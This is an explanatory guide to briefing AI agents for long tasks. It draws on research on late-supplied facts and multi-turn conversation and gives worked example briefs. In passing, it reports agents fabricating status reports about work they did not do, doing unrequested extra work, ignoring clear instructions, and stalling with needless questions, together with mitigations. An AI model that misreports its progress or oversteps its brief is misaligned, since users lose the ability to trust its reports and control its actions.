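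The contrast between goals and inputs is also weaker than the paper suggests. The researchers conclude that inputs keep their value until about halfway, but on MCP-Atlas an input supplied 30% or 50% of the way through a run raised success by three of a possible 24 points, a smaller share than a goal supplied at 30% retained. Inputs might still keep their value longer in general, since agents can find some of them on their own. In one task the user asked about "the customer database" without naming a table, and agents listed the tables and inspected the columns until they found it. But the results don't establish that a user can safely postpone inputs for longer than goals.

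For constraints, only SWE-Bench Pro is informative, because the full prompt was no better than the shortened one on the other two benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, success fell gradually from 0.81 when the agent received the constraint 10% of the way through the run to 0.68 at 90%, which was still 12 points higher than when it never received the constraint.

Most of these differences come from a few cases. The fall from 0.78 to 0.50 corresponds to five of 18 combinations of variant and model. Several cells scored higher than the full prompt, which shouldn't happen if the full prompt contains everything. For instance, code repair scored 1.00 with an input supplied at 10%, against 0.83 with the full prompt. Gulati and colleagues attribute this to chance and to the messages themselves, since a fact may stand out more in its own sentence than inside a long prompt.

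The researchers found a statistically significant benefit only for goals and constraints, only on tasks that always failed without the fact, and only up to 30% of the way through the run. They found no significant benefit for inputs or context at any point.

### Whether information after the halfway point does harm

According to the paper's abstract, giving an agent any kind of information after the middle of a run leaves it worse off than never giving it that information. If that were true, a user who remembered the date rule after that point should not mention it to the agent.

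The results don't support this in general. Of the table's 22 cells for information supplied at 70% or 90%, success was higher than without the information in 12, the same in four, and lower in six. Two of those six are for missing goals on MCP-Atlas, where success was 0.39 instead of 0.40. The largest fall, from 0.60 to 0.40, is in a row with five combinations, so it is a difference of one combination. The paper's text also contradicts its abstract. It reports that earlier is always better, that there is no sharp cutoff, and that late constraints didn't push success below the baseline on either MCP-Atlas or SWE-Bench Pro.

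Supplying a missing fact late can sometimes make the work worse. In a budget task from TheAgentCompany, the missing rule was that all figures should be in thousands. Agents that received the rule halfway through tried to rescale their existing figures, and some introduced rounding errors that lowered their scores on intermediate checks below those of agents that never received it. A late correction is usually still worth sending, but the user should check the parts the agent finished before the correction arrived.

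It is also unclear how the percentages carry over to long runs. Ten percent of a 20-action task is two actions, but 10% of a run lasting several hours could be 50 actions and half an hour of work. If the safe period depends on how much the agent has built on a guess, it may be much shorter than 10% of a long run. If agents begin long runs by reading and exploring, it may be longer. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because its longest tasks took about 120 actions with the full prompt.

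The researchers argue that their curves depend more on the task than on the model. For each model, they ranked the task variants by success rate, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Pairs of models scored between 0.78 and 0.87 on TheAgentCompany, and between 0.34 and 0.67 across all benchmarks. But models would also rank the variants similarly if they found the same tasks hard, so the agreement is weak evidence that a newer model would show the same decline over time.

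### The work an agent throws away

Success rates leave out part of the cost of a late fact, because an agent that starts over and succeeds counts the same as one that was right from the beginning. Gulati and colleagues therefore also counted the actions before the message that did not occur in a run with the full prompt:

| Benchmark | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
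| TheAgentCompany (share of earlier actions) | 0.0% | 9.6% | 13.7% | 17.6% | 21.7% |
| MCP-Atlas (share of earlier actions) | 38.4% | 39.7% | 49.2% | 52.6% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (number of actions) | 0.7 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 10.4 |

The number of wasted actions grows faster than the percentage, because each percentage applies to a larger number of actions. In a 20-action task on MCP-Atlas, the waste rises from 38.4% of the first two actions, which is less than one action, to 52.9% of the first eighteen, which is between nine and ten. These figures are upper limits, because some of the extra actions were useful exploration, such as looking through a database to find the right table.

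Tasks in TheAgentCompany and MCP-Atlas also differ in how they start. Those in TheAgentCompany tend to begin with steps the agent needs whatever the user wants, such as opening a browser and navigating to a page. In MCP-Atlas, the first or second action may already be wrong. The sales report would probably start like a task in TheAgentCompany, with the agent downloading invoices it needs under either date rule and only later doing something it would have to repeat.

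### When agents ask without a prompt from the user

A user might hope to leave facts out and have the agent ask for them in time. To see when agents ask, Gulati and colleagues ran another 300 sessions on incomplete tasks from TheAgentCompany, this time with a tool for questions:

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average time of first question | Sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the run | 3% |
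| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the run | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | never | not reported separately |

Although the instructions hinted, as in LHAW, that information was missing, the agents tended to do a good deal of work before asking. Most first questions (72%) came between a quarter and halfway through the task.

The researchers say GPT-5.2 asks too much, which seems harsh for a model that asked in about half of its sessions when every task was missing something. They also judge the questions too late to clarify goals, but the evidence that goal information helps most early in a run comes mainly from MCP-Atlas, while the questions come from a benchmark where goal information made little difference at any time. It is safer to conclude that these models often asked late or not at all. Sonnet 4.5 asked fewer questions, asked them later, and succeeded more often, but success rates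 were so low that other differences between the models could easily explain that.

More reasoning before acting doesn't seem to solve the problem. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) found in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that ordinary reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased. In their own method, the agent estimates how much an answer would improve the result before deciding whether to ask. In a household planning task, it met users' preferences 13 to 15% better than a model trained to ask for clarification, while asking a fifth as many questions. Agents can evidently learn to ask more sensibly, but users can't assume that an off-the-shelf agent will.

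### The same facts in one message or in several

The timing experiment used tasks with one or two missing facts, but users often reveal what they want in many small steps. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how that affects a chat model. They split about 600 complete instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving school mathematics problems. In one problem, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes.

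Fifteen models received each task in three forms: the original instruction, all the pieces as a list in a single message, and the pieces one message at a time from a simulated user. Performance fell by an average of 39% when the pieces arrived one at a time. Information lost or garbled in the splitting can't explain most of that drop, because models reached 95% of their original performance with the same pieces in a list. GPT-4.1, for example, wrote a correct database query 93% of the time from the original instruction, 86.5% from the list and 46% from separate messages.

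This was despite a scoring rule that favoured the conversations. Each conversation received the score of its best answer, so a model with five messages had up to five chances to be right (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, the conference version of the study).

The models could still do the tasks, but less reliably. Laban and colleagues ran each model ten times on every task in each form. The score at the 90th percentile, roughly the best a model could do, fell by 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points on average. A user who spreads out the facts may therefore get an excellent result on one attempt and a useless one on the next.

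The researchers traced this to a few behaviors. Models tended to answer before they had enough information, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then edit that first answer instead of reconsidering it. They also gave the most weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest, perhaps because their longer answers contained more assumptions.

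Three follow-up experiments matter for anyone who plans to add facts later:

- **Fewer pieces didn't help much.** With GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, results were already unreliable when the researchers split an instruction into just two messages, and splitting it into eight made little further difference.
- **Repeating everything at the end helped by about half.** GPT-4o averaged 59.1% on four of the tasks with separate messages. A final message that restated every piece raised this to 76.6%. The same list in a fresh conversation scored 90.9%, so the earlier answers were still getting in the way.
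- **Independent parts did no harm.** When the task was to translate a document and each message added two sentences, the models translated as well as when they had the whole document. Nothing in the later sentences required them to change what they had already written.

The 39% figure does not apply directly to agents. The models in this study had no tools, whereas an agent may notice its mistake when a program or query fails. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence that models commit to early assumptions, not as an estimate of the effect in coding work.

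### Whether training can remove the problem

If models go wrong out of habit when facts arrive over several messages, training should be able to change the habit. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, tried this with five small models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They first trained each model to wait or ask when details were missing. Then they gave one copy of the model all the facts at once and trained another copy, which received the facts over several messages, to match the first copy's final answer.

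The table shows accuracy on school mathematics problems:

| Model | All facts at once, before training | Separate messages, before training | Separate messages, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2% | 39.2% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5% | 44.7% | 71.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.0% | 58.9% | 78.7% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2% | 54.4% | 77.1% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4% | 61.2% | 82.4% |

The training closed between 75% and 100% of the gap. It also carried over to database queries and software commands after a little extra training in each. It lowered the smallest model's score by 7.6 points when that model received all the facts at once, but the other models kept nearly all of their ability.

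Learning to wait was only part of the solution. After only the first stage of training, Llama 3.1 8B reached 55.6%, less than half of the way to its final score. Chen and colleagues also tried telling the models, without extra training, to wait until they had everything, but this helped little and sometimes made things worse. A line in the brief such as "wait until I've told you everything" may therefore not be enough, at least with models of this size.

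This evidence all comes from short problems and a simulated user who never changed their mind. But it shows that the gap isn't a fixed property of language models, and a developer could reduce it in any new release without announcing it.

### Results with 2026 models

The larger models of 2026 have improved only slightly on the original test. Laban's team repeated it on models from GPT-5 onward, and the average loss of accuracy fell from 39% to 33%, according to *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, a February 2026 news report in The Decoder. On Python programming, some models lost only 10 to 20%.

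*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to long agent runs because it uses real code and real tools. On 75 demanding coding tasks, it compares giving the agent a complete specification at launch with having a simulated developer start with a vague request, inspect the agent's files, and introduce requirements one at a time. The developer is modelled on the terse, exacting users who are common in the SWE-chat data.

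| Model | Solved with full specification | Solved with gradual requirements | Increase in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | 3.2 times |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | 3.9 times |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 3.0 times |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | 1.7 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% | 3.3 times |

The two strongest models solved about half as many tasks when the requirements came gradually, and they cost far more to run. GPT 5.5's average cost per attempt rose from $2.78 to $9.84.

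Ignorance of the requirements explains only part of this. GPT 5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 ended up addressing more than 90% of the goals on average, but addressing a goal is easier than getting the code right. A model identified the causes of failure in 287 failed runs. About a third of the causes were technical mistakes, and another third were requirements that the user had stated earlier and the agent never implemented. In about 12%, the simulated user never mentioned something the agent needed, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. The researchers also ran the full specifications only once. With 75 tasks, Sonnet's loss of 2.5 points is about two tasks and may be due to chance, but a loss of 23 or 24 points is hard to attribute to chance.

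*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of the newest models, is good evidence that an incomplete start seldom ruins a run if somebody keeps responding. It gave eleven agents 72 bug-fixing tasks with a simulated user whose reports could be vague or even wrong about the cause. Claude Fable 5.1 fixed the most bugs in a single turn, 31.9%. By the eighth turn, GPT-6 Astra had fixed 81.9%. The user's later messages took account of which tests had failed, so the improvement comes from feedback and repeated attempts as well as from new facts. The study had no condition with a complete report at the start, so we can't tell how many of the seven extra turns a better brief would have saved.

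Which model receives the late facts also matters. Some users start with a strong model and switch to a cheaper one once the hard part seems to be over. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) tested switches in both directions on 535 of Laban's split tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the cheap model and Opus 4.7 as the strong one. Switching from Haiku to Opus recovered 86% of Opus's advantage in quality, while switching from Opus to Haiku recovered only 31%. The final model is the first to have all the requirements, so a user who has not yet given all of them should not switch to the cheaper model yet.

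### A rule for sorting facts

Whether a fact can wait seems to depend on how much of the agent's earlier work it would affect, whether the agent can redo that work, and whether the agent could have found the fact by itself. None of these experiments supports a simple rule by category, such as "goals now, inputs later".

Postponing a fact also saves little time if the user will have to supply it anyway. Writing it down takes the same few minutes now or later, and work the agent does without it may be wasted. Postponing makes sense when the agent will probably find the fact on its own, or when the user doesn't know it yet.

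For each fact that could go into the brief, a user can ask three things in order:

1. *Would a wrong guess spread through the work, or lead to something the agent can't undo?* If so, state the fact at launch, unless the agent is certain to find the right answer before it matters.
2. *Can the agent look it up cheaply, with only one plausible answer?* If so, leave it out or give a pointer. If two sources could both look right, name the correct one.
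3. *Does it only add to the result, or change something small?* If so, it can follow.

Applied to the sales report, this gives:

| Fact | What happens if it comes late | When to give it |
|---|---|---|
| The board counts sales by invoice date | The agent redoes the totals, charts and commentary | At launch |
| The report is for the board and must explain the changes | The agent restructures and rewrites most of the text | At launch |
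| Board papers must not name customers | The agent may already have circulated a draft with names | At launch |
| Where finance logs refunds | The agent spends a few queries searching, or uses an old copy | At launch if the link is at hand or several copies exist; otherwise the agent can look |
| The exchange rates for the quarter | The agent looks them up, but may choose a different source from finance | The agent can look, once it knows which source to use |
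| An extra page on returns by product | Nothing already written has to change | Can follow |
| The shade of blue for the charts | The agent changes a setting | Can follow |

Sometimes a fact that belongs at launch isn't known yet. For example, the director may still be waiting for finance to confirm the date rule. The director can name the open question in the brief and have the agent begin with work that doesn't depend on it, such as downloading the invoices, matching customers to regions and checking for duplicates. This keeps *C* in the earlier formula low until the answer arrives. No experiment described here tested this approach, but it follows from the same reasoning and has little downside if the agent has enough other work to do.

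The director should send the answer as soon as it is known instead of holding it to send with other changes. Waiting gives the agent more time to build on a guess, and in Laban's small test, splitting the information across fewer messages helped little.

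## Writing the brief: goal, reasons, inputs and limits

After sorting the facts, the sales director knows which ones the agent must have at launch. The director must still turn them into instructions, set limits on what the agent may do, and specify what it should return with the report.

Anthropic's post *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (April 2026) advises users to specify the whole task in the first message, including the intent, the constraints, the acceptance criteria (the tests that decide whether the result is good enough) and the locations of the relevant files. It also advises them to treat the agent like a capable engineer they delegate to, rather than a programming partner they guide line by line.

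Part of the reason is cost. Opus 4.7 reasons more after every user message, which Anthropic says makes it more coherent over long sessions but also uses more tokens, so five short messages tend to cost more than one message with the same content. It also says that vague requests that users clarify over many messages sometimes lead to worse work. Anthropic's post gives no figures, but the SWE-INTERACT results for the later Opus 4.8 support both points.

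This is a good reason to put into one message what the user would otherwise spread over several. It doesn't follow that a longer message is always better, and Anthropic's later guides warn against dictating too much.

### What to produce, and for whom

A brief should begin with what the agent must produce and who will use it. Users are more likely to give only a topic than to leave out the goal altogether. The agent then has to decide what to make, and it probably produces whatever is typical for that topic. A "sales report" with no stated reader could be a two-page summary or forty pages of tables.

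The choice of verb can affect whether a model does the work or only gives advice. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, if someone asks Claude to "suggest some changes", it will sometimes only suggest them even though the user wanted it to make them. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* gives developers a standing instruction to treat phrases such as "can you" and "help me" as requests to do the work. Anthropic's Fable 5 guide, by contrast, has an instruction for when a user describes a problem or thinks out loud. It tells the model to report its findings and not apply a fix until the user asks for one.

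A user often doesn't know which of these instructions an agent is following. If the director writes "the refunds for Spain look wrong", one agent may investigate and report while another edits the spreadsheet. "Find out why the refunds for Spain look wrong and report back" makes the request clear to either agent.

### Why the user wants it

The Fable 5 guide recommends briefly stating the larger task, who it is for and what the result will let them do before making the request. Anthropic says this lets the model connect the task to relevant information instead of inferring the user's purpose. It especially recommends this for long-running agents that draw on several strands of work.

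A reason can also make a rule more useful. Anthropic's general guide compares "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that a text-to-speech program will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. An agent given only the rule will avoid ellipses, but one given the explanation may also avoid tables and symbols that would sound just as bad.

Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*, a guide to the company's agent for office work, makes the same point more generally. A constraint only rules something out, while context helps the agent decide in situations the constraints don't cover.

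Suppose the board will use the sales report to divide next year's marketing budget, and the agent discovers that most of the fall in Spanish sales comes from one large invoice that went out a week late. An agent that knows about the budget has good reason to put the invoice on page one, since the board might otherwise cut the budget of a healthy region. Without that knowledge, it may mention the invoice only briefly on a later page. The director couldn't have written a rule about the invoice without knowing that it existed.

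Telling an agent the purpose of a task can also lead it to do extra work. An agent told about the budget might add a page of recommendations on how to divide it, so the brief should specify whether the director wants them.

None of the developers publishes a figure for how much giving reasons helps. But a reason usually takes one sentence, so it is worth including even if it only slightly reduces the chance of a misunderstanding.

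### Where the inputs are

An agent that has to search for an input may settle for a plausible substitute, such as last year's refunds file.

A model that isn't given a source sometimes relies on its own memory instead. *Effort* is a setting that controls how much a model thinks. At low effort, Fable 5.1 is less likely than Fable 5 to search and more likely to answer from memory, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*. Google's *Prompt design strategies* gives an example of how supplying a source can change an answer. When a user asked about a slowly blinking yellow light on a Google router, the model gave generic advice that began with unplugging everything. With the router's troubleshooting guide in the prompt, it told the user to check the Ethernet cable.

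A good pointer names the source and identifies which one to trust if two disagree. The director could write: "Take sales from the billing system. The customer database counts signed deals, so its total will be higher." The second sentence keeps the agent from spending an hour investigating a discrepancy the director already understands.

Inputs can also convey standards that are hard to put into words. The Cowork guide suggests giving the agent both an early draft and the final version of a past report, so that it can infer from the changes what the user cares about. For web page design, a rough working version generally gives better results than a description or a screenshot, according to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026).

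### What must not change, and what is out of scope

Some things must not change, such as the second-quarter figures that the company has already published. Other work, such as a sales forecast, might be useful but is out of scope because the user doesn't want it in this run.

Without such limits, agents sometimes do more than the user asked. Fable 5 occasionally drafts an email nobody requested or makes backup copies of code. Fable 5.1 may fix nearby code, extend a program's behavior in ways the task didn't mention, or add more tests than the change needs. Anthropic suggests telling Fable 5.1 to list these extras at the end as possible follow-ups instead of acting on them. With this instruction, unrequested additions fell substantially and task success didn't measurably change. Anthropic doesn't say how large the drop was, but this is one of the few pieces of advice in these guides that rests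 on a comparison.

The opposite fault is doing less than the user asked. Anthropic therefore suggests telling Fable 5.1 not to narrow, widen or swap the task without saying so. If one part turns out to be impossible, the agent should complete the others and explain what it left out.

The list of what is out of scope should include only the things a helpful colleague might do without asking, because nobody can list everything. For instance, an agent that finds an obvious typo in the refunds spreadsheet may well correct it. If finance doesn't want that, the director can write, "Don't edit the refunds spreadsheet. List any errors you find."

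A written limit can still fail. Tang and colleagues found that agents don't always follow instructions they have clearly received. When a mistake would be serious, it's safer to restrict the agent's access as well. An agent with read-only access to the spreadsheet can't edit it, however it interprets the brief.

### Which choices the agent may make

Some decisions come up only in the middle of the work. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* describes finding such unknowns deep in a project despite careful planning. When Claude runs into one, it has to act on its best guess of what the user wants.

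Users can improve these guesses by stating which decisions the agent can make itself. Otherwise the agent may stop too often or too rarely. GPT-6 Astra is more likely than OpenAI's earlier models to ask a question when the answer could change the result, and OpenAI warns that it may therefore stop where the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption. Fable 5.1 sometimes asks permission for a step the request already covered. By contrast, the agents Ji and colleagues tested often went ahead when they couldn't know which object the user meant.

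A sensible general rule, from Anthropic's wording for Fable 5.1, is that the agent should make routine decisions itself and ask the user only when different readings of the request would lead to materially different work. If a question comes up partway, the agent should first do everything that doesn't depend on the answer.

In the sales report, the agent can choose the structure, the charts and the order of the regions, but it shouldn't choose the date rule or decide which refunds count. The director can also state a preference for when two aims conflict, for example "If you run out of space, shorten the sections on the smallest regions first." A sentence like this can settle many small decisions. The brief needs more exact wording for the few decisions that require the agent to stop and wait.

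### What evidence to return

A model may report little evidence unless the user asks for it. After a long run, Fable 5.1's final message sometimes covers only the last step. Fable 5 can produce text full of shorthand and labels it made up while working, which a user who wasn't following the run won't understand.

The agent may also report work that it didn't do. Anthropic recommends telling Fable 5 to check every claim about its progress against a tool result from the same session, and to say so if it skipped something or hasn't verified it. In Anthropic's tests, this instruction nearly eliminated fabricated status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. Anthropic doesn't say how many reports the model fabricated without it.

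The best evidence is something the user can check much faster than they could redo the work. For the sales report, that could be a table showing how the agent got from the invoices to each regional total. The director can check one region in five minutes.

The agent should also list its assumptions, because correct totals wouldn't reveal that it had misunderstood the request. Wen and colleagues found that a report can cite its sources accurately and still miss much of what the user wanted.

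### How the developers' guides differ

OpenAI and Anthropic agree on most of this, but their models differ in how they treat instructions outside the brief. Many projects contain files of standing instructions for agents, often called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, and *skills*, which are saved instructions for recurring kinds of work. OpenAI strongly recommends checking these files before using GPT-6 Astra, because unclear or conflicting guidance in them may cause the model to pause early. A user can state in the brief that it takes precedence over any skill. OpenAI also suggests asking the model to name the file and quote the instruction that made it stop.

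Anthropic reports a milder problem from its staff's own use of Claude Code, where some requests combined "leave documentation as appropriate" with "DO NOT add comments". Claude could generally infer what the user meant, but doing so took more careful reasoning. With either company's models, the same brief can work well in one project and badly in another because of files the user has never read.

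Google's general advice for its Gemini models is to always include examples in a prompt, and it even suggests that clear examples can replace instructions. By contrast, Anthropic warns in its July post on context engineering that examples of how to use a tool limit its newest models to a narrow range of approaches.

The two positions can be reconciled. Google illustrates its advice with small tasks, such as choosing the better of two explanations of snow, where the examples show what kind of answer the user prefers. Anthropic's general guide also calls examples one of the most reliable ways to set format and tone. A sample of a good regional summary will probably help the sales agent, but showing it how somebody once searched the billing system may keep it from finding a better way.

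Google also advises splitting a complex job into a chain of prompts, one for each step, while Anthropic's Cowork guide recommends handing over the complete job. Splitting lets the user check each result before the next step, but a person or program has to pass the work along. Google's *Thinking prompting guide*, which covers models that reason before they answer, is closer to Anthropic's position because it recommends starting with general instructions that describe the preferred outcome.

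These two Google guides aren't specific to Gemini 4. According to Gulf News' *Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon AI for global developers and businesses* (2026), Google designed Argon to pause for confirmation before irreversible actions and to report missing or negative findings honestly. Leaving the limits out of a brief for Argon would still be unwise, because a model might not recognize that naming a customer in a board paper is irreversible.

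Such differences may not last long. Anthropic publishes separate prompting guides for its newer models, and OpenAI presents its suggested wording as a starting point to test. But Anthropic expected prompts for Fable 5 to work unchanged on 5.1, so users probably don't need to rewrite their briefs for every new version.

### When more instructions make the work worse

Too many instructions can make a recent model's work worse, which is a risk for a user who follows the Opus 4.7 advice by writing three pages of steps. Anthropic warns in the Fable 5 guide that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can lower the quality of its work. It suggests removing old instructions if the model does better without them.

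Anthropic followed similar advice with its own product, Claude Code. For models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, it removed more than 80% of the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a harness gives the model before any user message, with no measurable loss on its coding tests.

One of the deleted rules was to write no code comments (notes that explain the code to human readers) by default, and never more than one short line. Older models often wrote bad comments, so Anthropic accepted that the rule would sometimes be wrong, such as when very complex code needed a longer explanation. The new instruction is to match the comments and style of the surrounding code. It describes the result the user wants, and the model can apply it to cases where the old rule was wrong.

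The lack of measurable loss is decent evidence that the old rules had become unnecessary, but it doesn't show that they did harm. Anthropic has published no figures for the claim that old skills make Fable 5's work worse. A system prompt also differs from a brief. It has to suit every request users might make, as Anthropic points out, so a rigid rule in it is bound to be wrong for some of them. A brief covers one task that its author usually knows well, so a specific instruction is more likely to be right.

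Specifying too many steps is still likely to do harm. The Cowork guide warns that a step-by-step prompt can limit the agent to the steps the user thought of. If the director tells the agent to compare each region's sales with the previous quarter, the agent may never compare them with the same quarter a year earlier, and so miss that Spanish sales fall every summer.

The agent may also obey a detail that is wrong. Suppose the director writes "add up column F of the billing export", but someone in finance inserted a column last month and F now contains the amounts before discounts. An agent that had to find net sales for itself would read the column headings, but one told to use column F may just use it. This seems more likely the better a model follows instructions, though none of these guides measures how often it happens.

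Users can reduce the risk by separating what they know from what they suspect, as in "Spanish sales fell by 12%. I think the new distributor is the cause, but I haven't checked." Without "but I haven't checked", the agent may look only for evidence about the distributor. Users can also reduce the risk by giving the agent permission to object. In its wording for Fable 5.1, Anthropic asks the model to point out any real problem with the task in a sentence or two and then continue under stated assumptions.

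### Outcomes, limits and methods

Separating three kinds of instruction helps avoid both errors. An *outcome* describes the finished work, a *limit* describes what must not happen along the way, and a *method* describes how to do the work. A brief should usually be strict about outcomes and limits and leave most methods to the agent.

A user can test a method by imagining that the agent used a different one and still met every outcome and limit. If that result would be acceptable, the method doesn't belong in the brief. The director's first draft might come out like this:

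| First draft | Kind | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| "Write five pages for the board" | Outcome | Keep it |
| "Don't name customers" | Limit | Keep it |
| "Sort the billing export by country and add up column F" | Method | Replace it with "Give net sales for each region" |
| "Use bar charts" | Method | Replace it with "Make the changes since last quarter easy to see", unless the board's template requires bar charts |
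| "Count sales by invoice date" | Method | Keep it, because otherwise nobody can compare the totals with earlier reports |

The last row shows the most common reason for fixing a method, that results must be comparable. The Cowork guide gives the same example of a metric that must be calculated exactly the same way each time. Anthropic's general guide recommends numbered steps when their order or completeness matters, as in a safety inspection.

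The brief should also specify the method when a law or an auditor requires it, when other people's work depends on it, or when the user has already seen the obvious alternative fail. In each case, it should give the reason. If the brief explains why the agent must count by invoice date, the agent can apply the same reasoning to a credit note, which the rule doesn't mention.

How much method a brief should specify also depends on the model. Anthropic's old rule about comments was useful when models wrote bad comments, so a user who moves a job to a smaller or older model may have to put some steps back in the brief.

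For everything else, Anthropic's general guide suggests thinking of Claude as a brilliant new employee who doesn't know the company's norms. Such an employee can add up invoices without instructions, but can't know that the board expects invoice dates unless told.

### A worked example from software

The following request and brief are an illustration, not a record of a real run. A developer at a small company wants to write:

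> Speed up the invoice search.

An agent could reasonably misread this in several ways:

- The company has two invoice searches, one for its support staff and one for customers on its website. The agent may work on the wrong one.
- It could make the search faster by showing only the first 50 results, or by storing old results and showing them again. The search would then be quick and sometimes wrong.
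- It could install a separate search service that the company has to pay for and maintain.
- It could reorganize the results in a way that breaks another team's software.
- It could measure the speed on a test database with ten invoices and report success.

The left column of the table is a full brief of about 190 words. The right column explains what each sentence is for.

| Brief | Purpose of the sentence |
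|---|---|
| Make the invoice search in our support tool faster, so that searching by customer name takes less than one second. | Names the deliverable and a measurable goal, and rules out the search on the website |
| Support staff use it while customers wait on the phone, and it now takes about eight seconds. | Gives the users, the reason and a starting point for comparison |
| The code is in `support/search`, and the script `make_test_db` builds a test database as large as the real one. | Locates the inputs and prevents a speed test on ten invoices |
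| The search got slower around the March release, but I haven't checked whether the release is the cause. | Passes on a clue and marks it as unconfirmed |
| Every search must return the same invoices in the same order as it does now. | Rules out gaining speed by dropping results or showing old ones |
| Keep the format of the results unchanged, because the billing team's software reads it. | Protects another team's work and gives the reason, so that the agent can judge similar changes |
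| Use only the test database, never the live one. | Keeps experiments away from real customers' data |
| The customer page is slow too, but leave it alone and tell me what you notice. | Puts the most tempting extra job out of scope and gives the agent something to do with what it finds |
| Within `support/search`, choose whatever solution you think best. | Leaves the method to the agent |
| Put any database change in a migration file, because our release process applies nothing else. | Fixes one method that other people's work depends on (a migration file is a script that makes the same change to any copy of a database) |
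| Ask me before adding a new service or anything that costs money. | Reserves one decision for the user |
| When you finish, show me the times before and after for the searches in `slow_searches.txt`, together with the test results. | Asks for evidence that the user can check in a minute |
| List anything you assumed, skipped or couldn't check. | Shows where the agent had to guess |

The brief deliberately sets a target of one second instead of telling the agent to add an index, a structure that lets a database find rows without reading the whole table. To meet the target, the agent has to find out where the time goes. Many developers would suspect a missing index and make adding one the task, but the agent might then add it and stop, even if most of the eight seconds came from somewhere else.

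Not every task needs all thirteen sentences. If the company had only one invoice search and no other software read its results, two of the misreadings would be impossible and the brief could be shorter. The sentence about returning the same invoices would be worth keeping in almost any version, because a search could omit some invoices for months before anyone noticed.

### The same parts in a sales report

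The director's brief, again as an illustration, could be:

> Write a five-page report on third-quarter sales by region for the board, which will use it to divide next year's marketing budget. Explain what changed since the second quarter and why. Count sales by invoice date in the billing system, as we did last quarter. The customer database counts signed deals, so its total will be higher. Subtract the refunds in finance's spreadsheet (link). Don't edit the spreadsheet, but list any errors you find in it. Don't name customers, and send the report only to me. Leave out forecasts and budget recommendations. The structure and charts are up to you. Attach a table that shows how you got from the invoices to each regional total. List your assumptions and the evidence for each explanation.

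This brief has the same parts as the software brief, but the evidence serves a different purpose. The developer's agent can time a search to learn whether it has succeeded. No similar test can show whether a late invoice explains the fall in Spain. The table of totals lets the director check the arithmetic, but an explanation can be wrong even when every figure is right. The final sentence of the brief therefore asks for the evidence behind each explanation, which the director, who knows the Spanish market, can judge better than the agent can.

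## Setting the conditions for finishing, pausing and giving up

The brief for the invoice search sets a target of less than one second per search. It doesn't specify what the agent should do if it can't get below two seconds, or how long it should keep trying. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code by default stops when the work looks done, and any mistakes remain until the user notices them.

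A brief for a long run should cover four situations:

| Condition | When it applies | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | The result passes the acceptance check | Hand over the result with the evidence |
| Paused | The next step is irreversible, changes the scope, or needs something only the user has | Ask, then wait |
| Blocked | No permitted route leads to the goal | Report what it tried and what would help |
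| Out of budget | The time, money or attempts have run out | Stop and report how far it got |

It's easy to write only the first. The agent then has no acceptable way to end a run that is going badly.

### When the work is finished

OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, a guide to a feature of the company's coding agent, calls "Improve performance" a weak goal. Its stronger version is to complete 95% of requests on a checkout benchmark in under 120 milliseconds while the correctness tests still pass. An agent with this goal can tell that an improvement from 180 to 135 milliseconds isn't enough, and that getting below 120 by breaking a test doesn't count.

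A stronger goal names an end state, a way to check it, and something that must not change. The end state also has to be the right size. "Fix the failing checkout test" may be too narrow if the fault is in other software that the checkout depends on, while "Improve the whole system" is too broad to check.

Research is harder to check. OpenAI's example is an attempt to reproduce a finance paper whose original random seeds and trained models are unavailable. An agent told only to reproduce the paper could never properly finish, so it might present an approximation as a reproduction. The better goal is to attempt every headline result and then report which ones the agent reproduced, approximated or couldn't do.

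The same approach works for the sales report. The director could call it finished when the regional totals add up to the billing system's total minus refunds, and every change in sales either has an explanation backed by evidence or is labelled "unexplained". The agent can then finish without inventing a reason for the fall in Spain.

### When the agent should wait for the user

Anthropic's Fable 5 guide gives three reasons to pause: a destructive or irreversible action, a real change of scope, and a need for input that only the user can provide. The agent should then ask its question and end the turn. Anthropic says the model doesn't need a list of every possible case.

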